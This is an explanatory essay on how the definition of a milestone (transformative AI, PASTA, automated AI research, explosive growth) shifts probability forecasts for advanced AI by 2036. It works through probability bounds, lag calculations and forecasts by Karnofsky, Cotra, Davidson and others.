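# How the definition of the milestone changes the estimated probability of advanced AI by the mid-2030s

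## The ten percent claim and the four kinds of milestone

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Some forecasters give a date, and others give the probability that the event will happen by a date. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Holden Karnofsky gave a probability of at least ten percent that what he named transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. He defined it roughly as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

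Karnofsky was fairly but not highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would find at least a ten percent probability of transformative AI by 2036. He was highly confident that it would find at least one percent. Both are floor claims, meaning they set only a minimum probability. Someone who thinks transformative AI is ninety percent likely by 2036 therefore agrees with the ten percent claim, and only an argument for a probability below ten percent counts against it.

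In 2021 Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, restated the claim as a more than ten percent chance by 2036, and added about fifty percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He was now forecasting AI close enough to "PASTA" to count as transformative. PASTA is his acronym for AI that can automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology. His 2016 definition was slightly broader, because it could also be met in other ways, such as by AI able to do most paid work.

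Karnofsky based the ten percent mainly on long conversations, not a quantitative model. He spoke with three early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the core problems that AI had yet to solve. They found no clear sign that the list was especially long, or that any item on it would need decades of trial and error. A longer and more varied list, he wrote, could have made his estimate much lower. For comparison, he gave a chance of five percent or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same twenty years. In 2021 he also compared his figure with an estimate based almost entirely on how long, and with how much effort, people had been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work. That estimate was eight percent by 2036, with a range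 from one to eighteen. A forecaster who ignored the details of AI progress could therefore arrive at a figure just below Karnofsky's minimum of ten percent.

A ten percent chance mattered to Karnofsky because he was deciding where a philanthropist should put money and staff. He worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he reasoned by expected value and thought the stakes were so large that they more than made up for a probability of only ten percent. He considered twenty years urgent because philanthropy often takes that long to produce results. If the chance within twenty years had been negligible, he would still have funded the area, but with less priority.

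All of this depends on which event has the ten percent chance. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and its risks, wrote in a 2026 post on milestones for AI automation that for people whose timelines are only a few years long, a change in the definition of powerful AI "can easily double or triple" the median forecast. If two milestones lie four years apart, choosing the later one turns a forecast of two years into six, but a forecast of forty years only into forty-four. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the philosopher, lists "forecasting very different things while using the same words" as a common error.

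### Impact, tests, automation, growth

Most forecasts of "advanced AI" concern one of four kinds of event.

An impact milestone is a change in the world that AI causes, and forecasters judge it by its size. Transformative AI is the standard example. Luke Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (2019) that most people who heard the phrase thought it meant something much smaller, on the scale of the "4th industrial revolution" of business writing.

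A test milestone is a performance that someone has specified in writing beforehand. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a question of this kind, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, since August 2020. The betting site Manifold copied its conditions for a market, also called *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold's market requires, among other things, that a single unified software system reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges exchange text, images and audio files with the system and try to tell it from a person.

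The automation of AI research is a milestone reached when AI takes over a defined share of the work of building better AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an ordered series of such milestones. One of the earlier ones is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes as an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

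Explosive growth is an economic milestone. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines it as growth of more than thirty percent a year in gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. Since 1900, output has grown about three percent a year, a rate that doubles it every twenty to thirty years. At thirty percent, it would double every two to three years, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

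### From a working system to the statistics

A good deal has to happen between an AI system becoming able to do something and the result appearing in national accounts, so it helps to separate three stages. Existence means that a capable system runs somewhere, perhaps in a single company. Adoption means that people and firms across the economy use it. Measured effect means that this use shows up in figures such as world output. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists the things people mean by "timelines" and likewise separates the time until a system with particular capabilities from the time until some impact in the physical world. He also lists other end points, including the moment after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out.

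Test milestones fall in the existence category. The Metaculus question adds a small condition that the system must be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a qualifying system that a company builds but keeps secret does not yet count.

The Automated Coder is also an existence milestone, with a small element of adoption inside one firm. Its definition depends on what the leading company would prefer if it had to choose, so the milestone could be met without the company dismissing any engineers and without any visible effect on the rest of the economy.

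Explosive growth is clearly a measured-effect milestone. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu define it as world output in some year, as measured by the relevant statistical agencies, exceeding 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes a world economy that is only recovering from a disaster. Because the definition relies on measured output, nobody can confirm the milestone until the year's accounts are in.

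Impact milestones are the hardest to place. An industrial revolution seems to require at least adoption, and probably a measured effect. Yet parts of Karnofsky's fuller 2016 definition require only that AI systems be capable of certain work, and Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that the impact need not occur within the period, so long as developments in AI had more or less "locked in" that it would. He compared it with the first industrial revolution, whose eventual effects may have been close to guaranteed by 1810, though most came later. On that reading, transformative AI can arrive while growth figures still look ordinary. This makes the floor claim easier to satisfy than it sounds, but also harder to check, because people in 2036 could reasonably disagree about whether anything had been locked in.

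Some milestones are designed to span two stages. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes one such milestone, a population of AI systems that could survive and multiply without people. This self-sufficient AI would have to be both capable of running its own supply chain and in place throughout it.

One of the main disputes in the field is how far apart the stages lie. In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, that reaching an agreed capability threshold would have no direct consequences for businesses or policymakers. They argued that industries would first need many complementary innovations, and that diffusion is limited by how fast people and societies can change, however fast the technology improves. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that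 AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. A person could accept both these forecasts and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the forecasts are about when such AI will exist and the argument is about how long adoption takes after that. The two camps do disagree about how much a capable system changes by itself, before the rest of the economy has absorbed it.

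Metaculus asks forecasters how fast the world economy will be growing five years after AGI. In a 2026 snapshot, the median answer was 7.4 percent, which is more than double the usual rate but about a quarter of the thirty percent that counts as explosive growth. Only 35 people had answered, so the figure deserves little weight as a prediction, but it shows that forecasters can expect AGI without expecting explosive growth within a few years.

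### How to read a median and a probability by a date

Any careful forecast is based on a probability distribution over future dates, with some probability left for "never". The probability of reaching the milestone by a given date is the sum of the probabilities for all dates up to then. The median is the date at which that sum reaches fifty percent.

A forecast's median date and its probability by a given year can both be read from the same distribution. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60 percent chance by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035, which puts his median before 2030. Metaculus reports the dates by which the cumulative probability reaches 25, 50 and 75 percent. In the 2026 snapshot, those dates for the first general AI system were March 2028, 8 November 2030 and October 2036. Quoting only "2030" leaves out the roughly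 25 percent chance that forecasters gave to a date after October 2036.

A late median is therefore no evidence of a low early probability. A forecaster might think, at the end of 2026, that the milestone has a three percent chance of arriving in each coming year, provided it has not already arrived. The chance that it fails to arrive in ten years is then 0.97^10, or about 0.74, which leaves a 26 percent chance that it arrives by the end of 2036. That is more than twice the ten percent floor, even though the forecaster's median, the year when the cumulative probability reaches fifty percent, is 2049.

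Karnofsky's 2021 estimates follow the same pattern, with a median around 2060 and more than ten percent by 2036. Toby Ord gave a more recent estimate in July 2026, when he told Robert Wiblin that his median for transformative AI was 2038 and that he could not rule it out within nine months. Ord uses the term for AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of science, which is not Karnofsky's definition. Ord's median alone is almost enough to show that he gives his own milestone at least a ten percent chance by the end of 2036. A forecaster with a median in 2038 and less than ten percent by the end of 2036 would have to put more than forty percentage points of probability into the following two years at most, and Ord argues for a broad spread.

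A forecast's most likely single year can also differ from its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published that April, describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction of the date, but Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added in November that 2027 had been their modal year, the one with the highest probability, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode comes before the median when a forecast peaks early and has a long tail of later dates.

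A headline probability can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated its forecasts on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. To estimate what will actually happen by 2036, readers have to lower those probabilities to account for any slowdown they expect.

### Twenty years in 2016, ten years now

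"By 2036" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Karnofsky's claim falls between the two, because he wrote "within the next 20 years" on 6 May 2016, so the period ends in May 2036. Muehlhauser confirmed in 2019 that 2036 came from adding twenty years to the date of the prediction. Counting to the end of 2036 instead of the beginning adds about two percentage points for the forecaster with a three percent chance each year. That difference mattered little in 2016, but one year is now a tenth of the time remaining.

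A forecast made in December 2026 for the end of 2036 covers about ten years, while Karnofsky's covered twenty, so ten percent is now a stronger claim. Suppose that in 2016 someone gave transformative AI exactly a ten percent chance of arriving within twenty years, spread evenly at about half a percent a year. If it had not arrived by now and they had learned nothing since, they would give it about a five percent chance of arriving in the next ten years. A forecast of ten percent by the end of 2036 now requires a yearly chance of about one percent, twice the rate needed in 2016.

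## How the probability of one milestone limits the probability of another

Karnofsky gives transformative AI a probability of at least ten percent. Whether the automation of AI research or explosive growth must also be at least that probable depends on which of these events can happen without the others. The rules for comparing these probabilities come from probability theory and don't depend on any view about AI, so the forecasts in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

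### When one milestone requires another

Suppose that milestone B cannot happen unless milestone A has happened. Every possible future that contains B by some date T then also contains A by that date, and some futures may contain A alone. So

P(B by T) ≤ P(A by T).

A bettor can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who breaks this rule and is willing to trade at their own probabilities. For example, a forecaster might give A 30 percent and B 40 percent, even though B cannot happen without A. The bettor buys a ticket from the forecaster for 30 cents that pays a dollar if A happens, and sells the forecaster a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if B happens. This puts the bettor ten cents ahead. If both A and B happen, the two payments cancel, and if neither happens, nothing is paid, so the bettor keeps the ten cents either way. If only A happens, the bettor collects another dollar. *Consistency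 Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to score AI forecasters, measuring an inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee from it.

Any lower bound on the probability of the harder milestone, B, is therefore also a lower bound for the easier one, A. If B has at least a ten percent chance of happening by 2036, so does A. Upper bounds carry over from A to B, so if A has at most a five percent chance by that date, B cannot have more.

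Neither inference works in reverse. A probability of at least 50 percent for A sets no minimum for B, which might be close to impossible even if A happens. Similarly, A might be nearly certain even if B has a probability of at most five percent. For example, being sure that AI will soon write almost all software is not, by itself, a reason to expect explosive growth.

The same logic applies to deadlines, because anything that happens by 2032 has also happened by 2036. A lower bound on the probability of the harder milestone by one date is therefore also a lower bound on the probability of the easier milestone by any later date. If the harder milestone must also come some minimum time after the easier one, the upper bound on its probability becomes tighter. For example, if explosive growth must come at least two years after AI research is automated, its probability by mid-2036 cannot exceed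 the probability that AI research is automated by mid-2034.

This reasoning assumes that B requires A, which is sometimes true by definition. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds for any field of work. At adequacy, a field that lost all its people would still produce something. At parity, removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed it up. Parity implies adequacy, because removing the AIs can't reduce a field's progress by more than 100 percent, so removing the people must reduce it by less than that. Supremacy implies parity, as long as removing the AIs would slow the field at all. A lower bound on the probability of supremacy in AI research is therefore also a lower bound for parity and adequacy.

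Cotra has also defined "full automation" of AI research as the point when the leading company would slow down by less than 25 percent if it dismissed its technical staff. She describes this as somewhat beyond parity, and in practice it very likely would be, but the definitions do not guarantee it. For example, a company that would slow down by 20 percent without its technical staff and by 10 percent without its AIs would meet the condition for full automation but fall short of parity.

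For milestones of different kinds, the requirement is usually a belief about how the world works. Nothing in the definition of explosive growth mentions AI research. A forecaster may think that growth of 30 percent a year is out of reach until AI has automated its own development, but another may think that cheap robots and competent office software would be enough. For anyone who is less than certain of the requirement, the rule becomes

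P(B by T) ≤ P(A by T) + P(B by T without A).

If A has a six percent chance and B has a three percent chance of arriving without A, the probability of B is at most nine percent, rather than the six percent limit that would apply if B required A.

### When neither requires the other

If two milestones can each occur without the other, the probability of one sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the probability of the other. For example, one milestone might be an AI system passing a battery of tests, one of which requires a robot to assemble something with its hands, and the other might be office software raising world growth to six percent a year. The software needs no robot, so growth could reach six percent before any system passes the battery. A single system in a laboratory could also pass the battery years before AI has any visible effect on the economy. A forecaster can therefore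 consistently give the battery 40 percent and the growth milestone 15 percent, or the reverse.

The probabilities of two events give only a range for the probability that both happen. The upper limit is the smaller of the two probabilities, and the lower limit is their sum minus 100 percent, or zero if that is negative. If the probabilities are 40 and 15 percent, the chance of both is between zero and 15 percent. If they are 70 and 60 percent, it is between 30 and 60 percent.

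Only conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another does or does not happen, can link the two milestones:

P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose AI has a 40 percent chance of passing the test battery (A), and the economic effect (B) has a 30 percent chance of occurring if AI passes and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. The total probability of B is then 0.12 + 0.03, or 15 percent. If the 5 percent becomes 20, the total rises to 24 percent, even though the probability of B if AI passes hasn't changed. Estimating B therefore requires an argument about what would happen if AI doesn't pass the tests, as well as one about what would happen if it does.

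Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If A does not happen, the question "if A happens, will B?" resolves to "None", and nobody learns whether the forecasts were good. Checking whether forecasts follow the rules of conditional probability can still be useful. Among the language models Paleka and colleagues tested, consistency with some of these rules had a correlation above 0.9 with forecasting accuracy. But consistency looks more like a sign of good forecasting than a cause, because adjusting a model's answers to satisfy chosen rules did not improve its accuracy. The accuracy scores also came from questions that resolved within months, so the correlation might be weaker for forecasts about the next decade.

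### The lag formula

When B does require A, there is a more informative way to connect them than a ceiling. Call the time from A to B the lag. B happens by the deadline T if A happens at some earlier date t and the lag is no longer than the time left, T − t. Adding up over all the possible dates of A gives

P(B by T) = sum over t of P(A at t) × P(lag ≤ T − t, given A at t).

The formula assumes that B can happen only after A. If B can also happen without A, the probability of that has to be added separately.

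In this example, A is research automation, B is explosive growth, and the deadline is mid-2036, close to the end of Karnofsky's twenty years. A forecaster thinks research automation has a 20 percent chance of arriving around each of three dates: mid-2028, mid-2031 and mid-2034. That adds up to 60 percent, leaving 40 percent for later or never. The forecaster must also estimate how likely explosive growth is to follow within eight, five and two years, the time left before the deadline in each case. The table shows the results for a shorter and a longer set of lags.

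| Research automation arrives | Probability | Years left | Shorter lags: chance that growth follows in time | Product | Longer lags: chance that growth follows in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 20% | 8 | 35% | 7.0% | 25% | 5.0% |
| Mid-2031 | 20% | 5 | 15% | 3.0% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Mid-2034 | 20% | 2 | 2% | 0.4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total | 60% | | | 10.4% | | 7.2% |

With the shorter lags, the probability of explosive growth is just above the ten percent threshold, and with the longer ones it is below. A person can assign 60 percent to research automation and seven percent to explosive growth without contradiction. Two people who agree completely about research automation can still disagree about whether the probability of explosive growth exceeds ten percent, because they disagree about the years afterwards.

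About two thirds of each total comes from the 2028 row, so the totals depend a good deal on how the forecaster divides the 60 percent among the three dates. If the forecaster moves ten points from mid-2034 to mid-2028, making the split 30, 20 and 10 percent, the shorter lags give a 13.7 percent probability of explosive growth. With a split of 10, 20 and 30 percent, they give 7.1 percent. The probability of research automation by 2036 is 60 percent in every case.

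For growth to have at least a ten percent probability, its chance of following research automation in time must be at least ten percent divided by the probability of automation. Someone who gives research automation a 60 percent probability therefore needs to think that growth has at least a one in six chance of following in time, averaged over the possible dates of automation. The minimum is one in nine at 90 percent and one in two at 20 percent. If the probability of automation is below ten percent, the probability of growth is too, however short the lag between them.

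Finally, suppose the forecaster with the longer lags no longer assumes that explosive growth requires research automation. In the 40 percent of futures where research automation does not arrive by mid-2036, they now give explosive growth a 10 percent chance of happening another way. This adds 4 percentage points, raising the total from 7.2 to 11.2 percent. A forecaster whose estimate is near the floor can therefore cross it by changing only this assumption.

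### Why the gap between median dates overstates the lag

Subtracting a forecaster's median date for one milestone from their median date for a later one usually overstates the typical lag between the two. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives median dates about 3.5 years apart for parity in AI research and for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). But his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years, given that parity comes before 2035.

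His main reason is that the distributions have long right tails. Each step has some chance of taking very long, and the total is long if either step is. The AI Futures Project attributes such tails in AI forecasts partly to slower growth in computing power and the number of researchers in later years, which spreads the probability of a late milestone over many years.

The difference between the median times to two milestones can be far from the median lag between them. Suppose A takes two years with probability 60 percent and ten years with probability 40 percent, and the lag from A to B has the same odds, independently. The median for each step is two years. The chance that both steps are quick, for a total of four years, is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The chance that exactly one is slow, for a total of twelve years, is 48 percent, and the chance that both are slow, for a total of twenty,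 is 16 percent. The median time to B is therefore twelve years. Subtracting the median time to A gives a lag of ten years, although the median lag is two.

Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, prove a result about financial losses that covers a common family of such distributions. It applies when two waiting times are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The exponential function converts these logarithms back into years. It curves upwards, so it never falls below its tangent line, and the tangent at each waiting time's median gives an approximation that is never larger than the true waiting time. These approximations follow bell curves and have the same medians as the true waiting times. When two independent quantities follow bell curves, the median of their sum is the sum of their medians, so the median of the true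 total must be at least the sum of the two medians.

Chen and colleagues also show that, when the averages are finite, the inequality cannot hold at every percentile unless the quantities always rise and fall together, in which case the percentiles add. In the example above, the 80th percentile of each step is ten years, but the 80th percentile of the total is twelve, well short of twenty. Someone who adds one pessimistic estimate to another gets a date that is too late, because long delays seldom occur in both steps.

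Budget planners run into the same problem. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, from the US Government Accountability Office, estimates the cost of a programme to buy 32 unmanned aircraft. Adding up the most likely cost of each component gives $2.47 billion. When the analysts simulate the whole range of costs, the median is $2.61 billion, and the chance of spending $2.47 billion or less is only about 15 percent. Much of the skew comes from software, which most likely costs about $35.5 million per aircraft but could cost as little as $32.3 million or as much as $52.5 million. The case differs slightly from Greenblatt's, because the most likely value of a right-skewed cost is even lower than its median.

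Greenblatt adds in a footnote that he would expect a shorter wait for top-expert AI if research parity came in mid-2028 than if it came later. His figure of 1.75 years excludes futures in which parity comes in 2035 or later, where the lags are probably longer, so some of the difference between 1.75 and 3.5 years comes from this exclusion rather than from the skew. The correlation between early arrival and short lags also partly offsets the effect of the skew. In the two-step example, if both steps were always quick together or slow together, the median total would be four years, and subtracting the medians would give the right lag.

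The lag formula should use the lag itself. If parity arrives in mid-2034, the chance that top-expert AI follows by mid-2036 is a little better than even with a median lag of 1.75 years, but below even with a median lag of 3.5 years.

Medians can also mislead about which of two milestones will come first. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* distinguishes two gaps after AI reaches the human range, one until superhuman AI and one until human-range AI has spread through the economy. Because the median for the superhuman gap is shorter, the post concludes that superhuman AI comes first in most futures. This inference is reasonable when the two distributions have similar shapes, but it can fail when they don't. Suppose one gap is two years with probability 51 percent and ten years otherwise, while another, independent gap is one year with probability 49 percent and three years otherwise. The first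 has the lower median, two years compared with three, but is shorter only about a quarter of the time.

### Conditions hidden in a forecast

A forecast that begins "if nobody slows development down" gives a conditional probability. The unconditional probability also depends on how likely a slowdown is. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 12 percent chance by 2036 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that nobody will. The futures without a slowdown then contribute 0.12 × 0.70 = 0.084, or 8.4 percent. The futures with a slowdown may add to this, but if a slowdown never makes the milestone more likely, the total is between 8.4 and 12 percent. The unconditional probability may therefore be below the ten percent floor even though the conditional probability is above it.

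The wording of the condition varies. The AI Futures Project had been unclear about whether its forecasts were conditional before it settled on "as fast as is technically feasible". In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which allows a small one. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post, mostly leaves out aggressive policies to slow AI but includes ordinary regulation, and says this may be a mistake.

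Treating the condition as certain would be hard to justify. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, went further and argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international slowdown. Some forecasters are trying to make the condition false, though governments may refuse these requests.

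The effect of a slowdown on the estimate depends on its length. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies this proposal to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with an AI model only slightly behind the newest one. That delay would hardly change a forecast for 2036, but a pause that added five years to every lag in the table would leave three years for growth to follow a 2028 arrival and none for the later dates. Even with the shorter lags, the chance of explosive growth by mid-2036 would fall from 10.4 percent to three percent at most.

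The probability of one milestone limits the probability of another only when both forecasts assume the same conditions. For example, a forecaster might give the harder milestone a 40 percent chance assuming no slowdown, and the easier one a 35 percent chance without that assumption. These forecasts can be consistent. If the chance of no slowdown is 70 percent and a slowdown would rule out the harder milestone by the deadline, the harder milestone's unconditional probability is 28 percent, which is below 35 percent.

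## Transformative AI defined by its impact

In 2016 Karnofsky defined transformative AI in two ways, by a comparison with history and by a list of things AI would have to be able to do. People usually quote the comparison, but he thought it left a lot of room for judgment and used the list for his forecast.

### The two definitions of 2016

AI meets this definition if it "precipitates" a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To show how large that is, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much bigger than the changes that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. In a separate report on the industrial revolution, Muehlhauser reserved the word "transformative" for changes of that size and placed the Green Revolution, the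 spread of high-yield crops in the twentieth century, below that level.

The list has three entries, and AI that fits any one of them counts:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that ultimately gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do, without help and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, or both.
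- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The entry about jobs concerns only what AI can do, so AI could meet it before anyone had lost a job. Its tasks are fixed as of 2016, so the target stays the same even if people move into new kinds of work as machines take over the old ones. The alternative condition, half the world's wages, may be easier to meet because pay is so much higher in rich countries. AI that could do only well-paid office work might reach half of all wages well before it could do half of all jobs. The other two entries depend on what happens later. A system that in 2035 could do all the work of scientists would count only if the technology it could develop went on to change the world.

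Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the list would "quite likely" meet the comparison too. For example, AI might be able to do most jobs while laws or public resistance prevent it from doing them, which would satisfy the list without any transition. Or AI tools might help human scientists find a very cheap source of energy that remakes the economy. AI would then have precipitated a transition but might not meet the list, because it would have needed human help, it might still be unable to do most jobs, and the new energy source would not be an AI technology.

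This affects the floor because the ten percent is the chance of meeting the list. If "quite likely" means 80 percent, meeting the list contributes only eight percentage points to the chance of an AI-driven industrial revolution. Cases like the energy example would have to add another two points for the total to reach ten percent.

Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a generally less restrictive term than AGI or superintelligence. Either of those would probably satisfy the entry about jobs, but AI could also transform the world through a few fields. One of his examples was AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. He based the ten percent partly on this breadth, writing that there were many possible paths to transformative AI and that some did not require AI to replicate most functions of the human brain.

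### When the impact only has to become inevitable

Muehlhauser's footnote about impact being "locked in" refers to "the next few decades", not to 2036 in particular. But the same reading fits the ten percent claim, because he restated it as a chance that transformative AI "will be developed by 2036", and development can come long before the effects.

The milestone is easier to reach if an AI-driven transition only has to become inevitable, not actually happen. If the forecaster from the first section sees a three percent chance of it becoming inevitable in each coming year, the probability that it does so by the end of 2036 is 26 percent. If the transition itself always comes five years later, it must become inevitable by the end of 2031 to happen by the end of 2036, and the probability falls to 14 percent. With a delay of eight years the probability is 6 percent, and with ten years or more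 it is zero. A forecaster who expects AI to spread as slowly as steam power could therefore accept the floor claim if the transition only has to become inevitable, but reject it if the transition has to happen.

The easier reading gives a noticeably higher probability only if the impact becomes inevitable well before it occurs. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a system will have transformative impacts is not yet determined when its developer releases it. If they are right, the transition becomes inevitable only as firms and governments adopt the technology. The date it becomes inevitable would then be close to the date it occurs, so the two readings would have similar probabilities.

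This reading makes it much harder to judge whether the milestone has been met. In 2036, someone would have to show that no war, ban or technical failure could still stop the transition, and that it would eventually be as large as the industrial revolution. Even with two centuries of hindsight, Muehlhauser was not certain that the effects of the industrial revolution were guaranteed by 1810. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose builders knew they had succeeded when it exploded. They conclude that people can meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect. An impact that has not yet happened seems even harder to identify.

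Karnofsky's entry about jobs is easier to check, since researchers could in principle try AI systems on a sample of job tasks from 2016. But he specified no tests. He called the list "far from precise" and intended it to help people judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived.

### The move to PASTA

By 2021, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky had reworded the definition of transformative AI to AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He focused on PASTA, which could be one system or several working together, hoping to avoid some of the baggage of the AGI debate. He thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to bring about such a future. Innovation currently depends on a limited supply of human minds, but PASTA systems could copy themselves and look for cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would produce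 more ideas.

Karnofsky's new probabilities (more than ten percent by 2036, about fifty by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100) are for something "PASTA-like enough to qualify" as transformative AI, which is close to the 2016 milestone but not identical. PASTA most resembles the 2016 entry about scientists. It is harder to meet because it must automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology, whereas in 2016 the ability to develop one sufficiently important technology was enough, but easier in that it counts before anyone has seen its effects on the world. Surveillance systems and AI that can do most jobs no longer count on their own, unless "PASTA-like enough" is read loosely enough to include them.

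The definition of PASTA also sets no minimum for how much faster science must become, although Karnofsky expected a dramatic acceleration. If AI took over research one task at a time, it might automate the last few percent of tasks while science was still advancing at a familiar pace.

He also forecast some of the consequences separately. If PASTA is developed this century, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that humans as we know them would soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events. If the same chance applies to PASTA arriving by 2036, then at least a 10 percent chance of PASTA by that date implies at least a 5 percent chance of PASTA by that date followed by this change. He admitted that the long record of steady economic growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

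Both of his claims give only a lower bound, so we can't tell from them whether he had changed his mind. Someone whose private estimate fell from 25 percent in 2016 to 15 percent in 2021 could have written "at least ten percent" the first time and "more than ten percent" the second.

### The milestones in the 2021 table

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky summarised the evidence for his 2021 probabilities in a six-row table. He classed two rows as probability estimates and the other four as about the burden of proof, meaning how strong the evidence for early transformative AI would have to be. Two of the burden-of-proof rows, on whether this could be the most important century and on past hype about AI, do not forecast an AI milestone. The other four rows in the table cover four different milestones.

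| Method | Milestone it forecast | Probability by 2036 | Role in Karnofsky's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | About 20% | Probability estimate |
| Biological anchors | The computing power needed to train transformative AI becomes affordable | More than 10% | Probability estimate |
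| Davidson's priors | AGI: computer programs do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 8% (range 1–18%) | Burden of proof |
| Economic models and history | Explosive growth | None given; one extrapolation points to 2043–2065 | Burden of proof |

Even the term "high-level machine intelligence" had changed meaning. An earlier survey, which Karnofsky cited in 2016, used it for AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than the later definition, which required AI to do every task better and more cheaply.

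The biological anchors estimate comes from a 2020 report by Cotra. Her method starts from the computing power of the human brain and estimates how much computation it would take to train a model of that size to do the hardest things people do. As the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar describe it, the report then models when that much computing power would be attainable, meaning when somebody could afford it. *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the report, gives a ten percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, so the estimate met Karnofsky's floor five years earlier than required.

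Cotra also defined transformative AI in her own way, as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. A system could therefore meet this definition while the economy was still growing at its usual rate. Applying the definition requires estimating what would happen under full adoption, which an economist could at least try to model, rather than judging whether the impact is inevitable.

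Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her probability for 2036 was much higher than before, partly because progress had been surprisingly fast and partly because she had set a less demanding threshold. She had originally pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. She now thought it was enough for AI to automate most of the work of machine learning research, since such AI would soon help to build AI that could do the rest.

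Davidson approached the question as if he knew almost nothing about AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and who since then had received only yearly figures for the effort going into AI and the news that AGI had not arrived. In the simplest version of his model, every year is a trial that might produce AGI, and every failure makes success in the next year a little less likely. If the chance in the first year was 1/X, then after m years of failure the chance of success within the next n years is

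n / (X − 1 + m + n).

Davidson's central choice for the chance of AGI in the first year of research was 1/300. After 65 years without success, from 1956 to 2020, this gives a chance of 16/380, or about 4 percent, for the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036. The result rises to 8 percent when he counts researchers' working years instead of calendar years, and to 15 percent when he counts computing power, because both were growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. Davidson combined these versions and allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, which gave his overall estimate of 8 percent. The range around it comes from other inputs that he found plausible. His central estimates for later dates were 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100.

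He chose 2036 partly so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's claim. The dates match, but the milestones don't.

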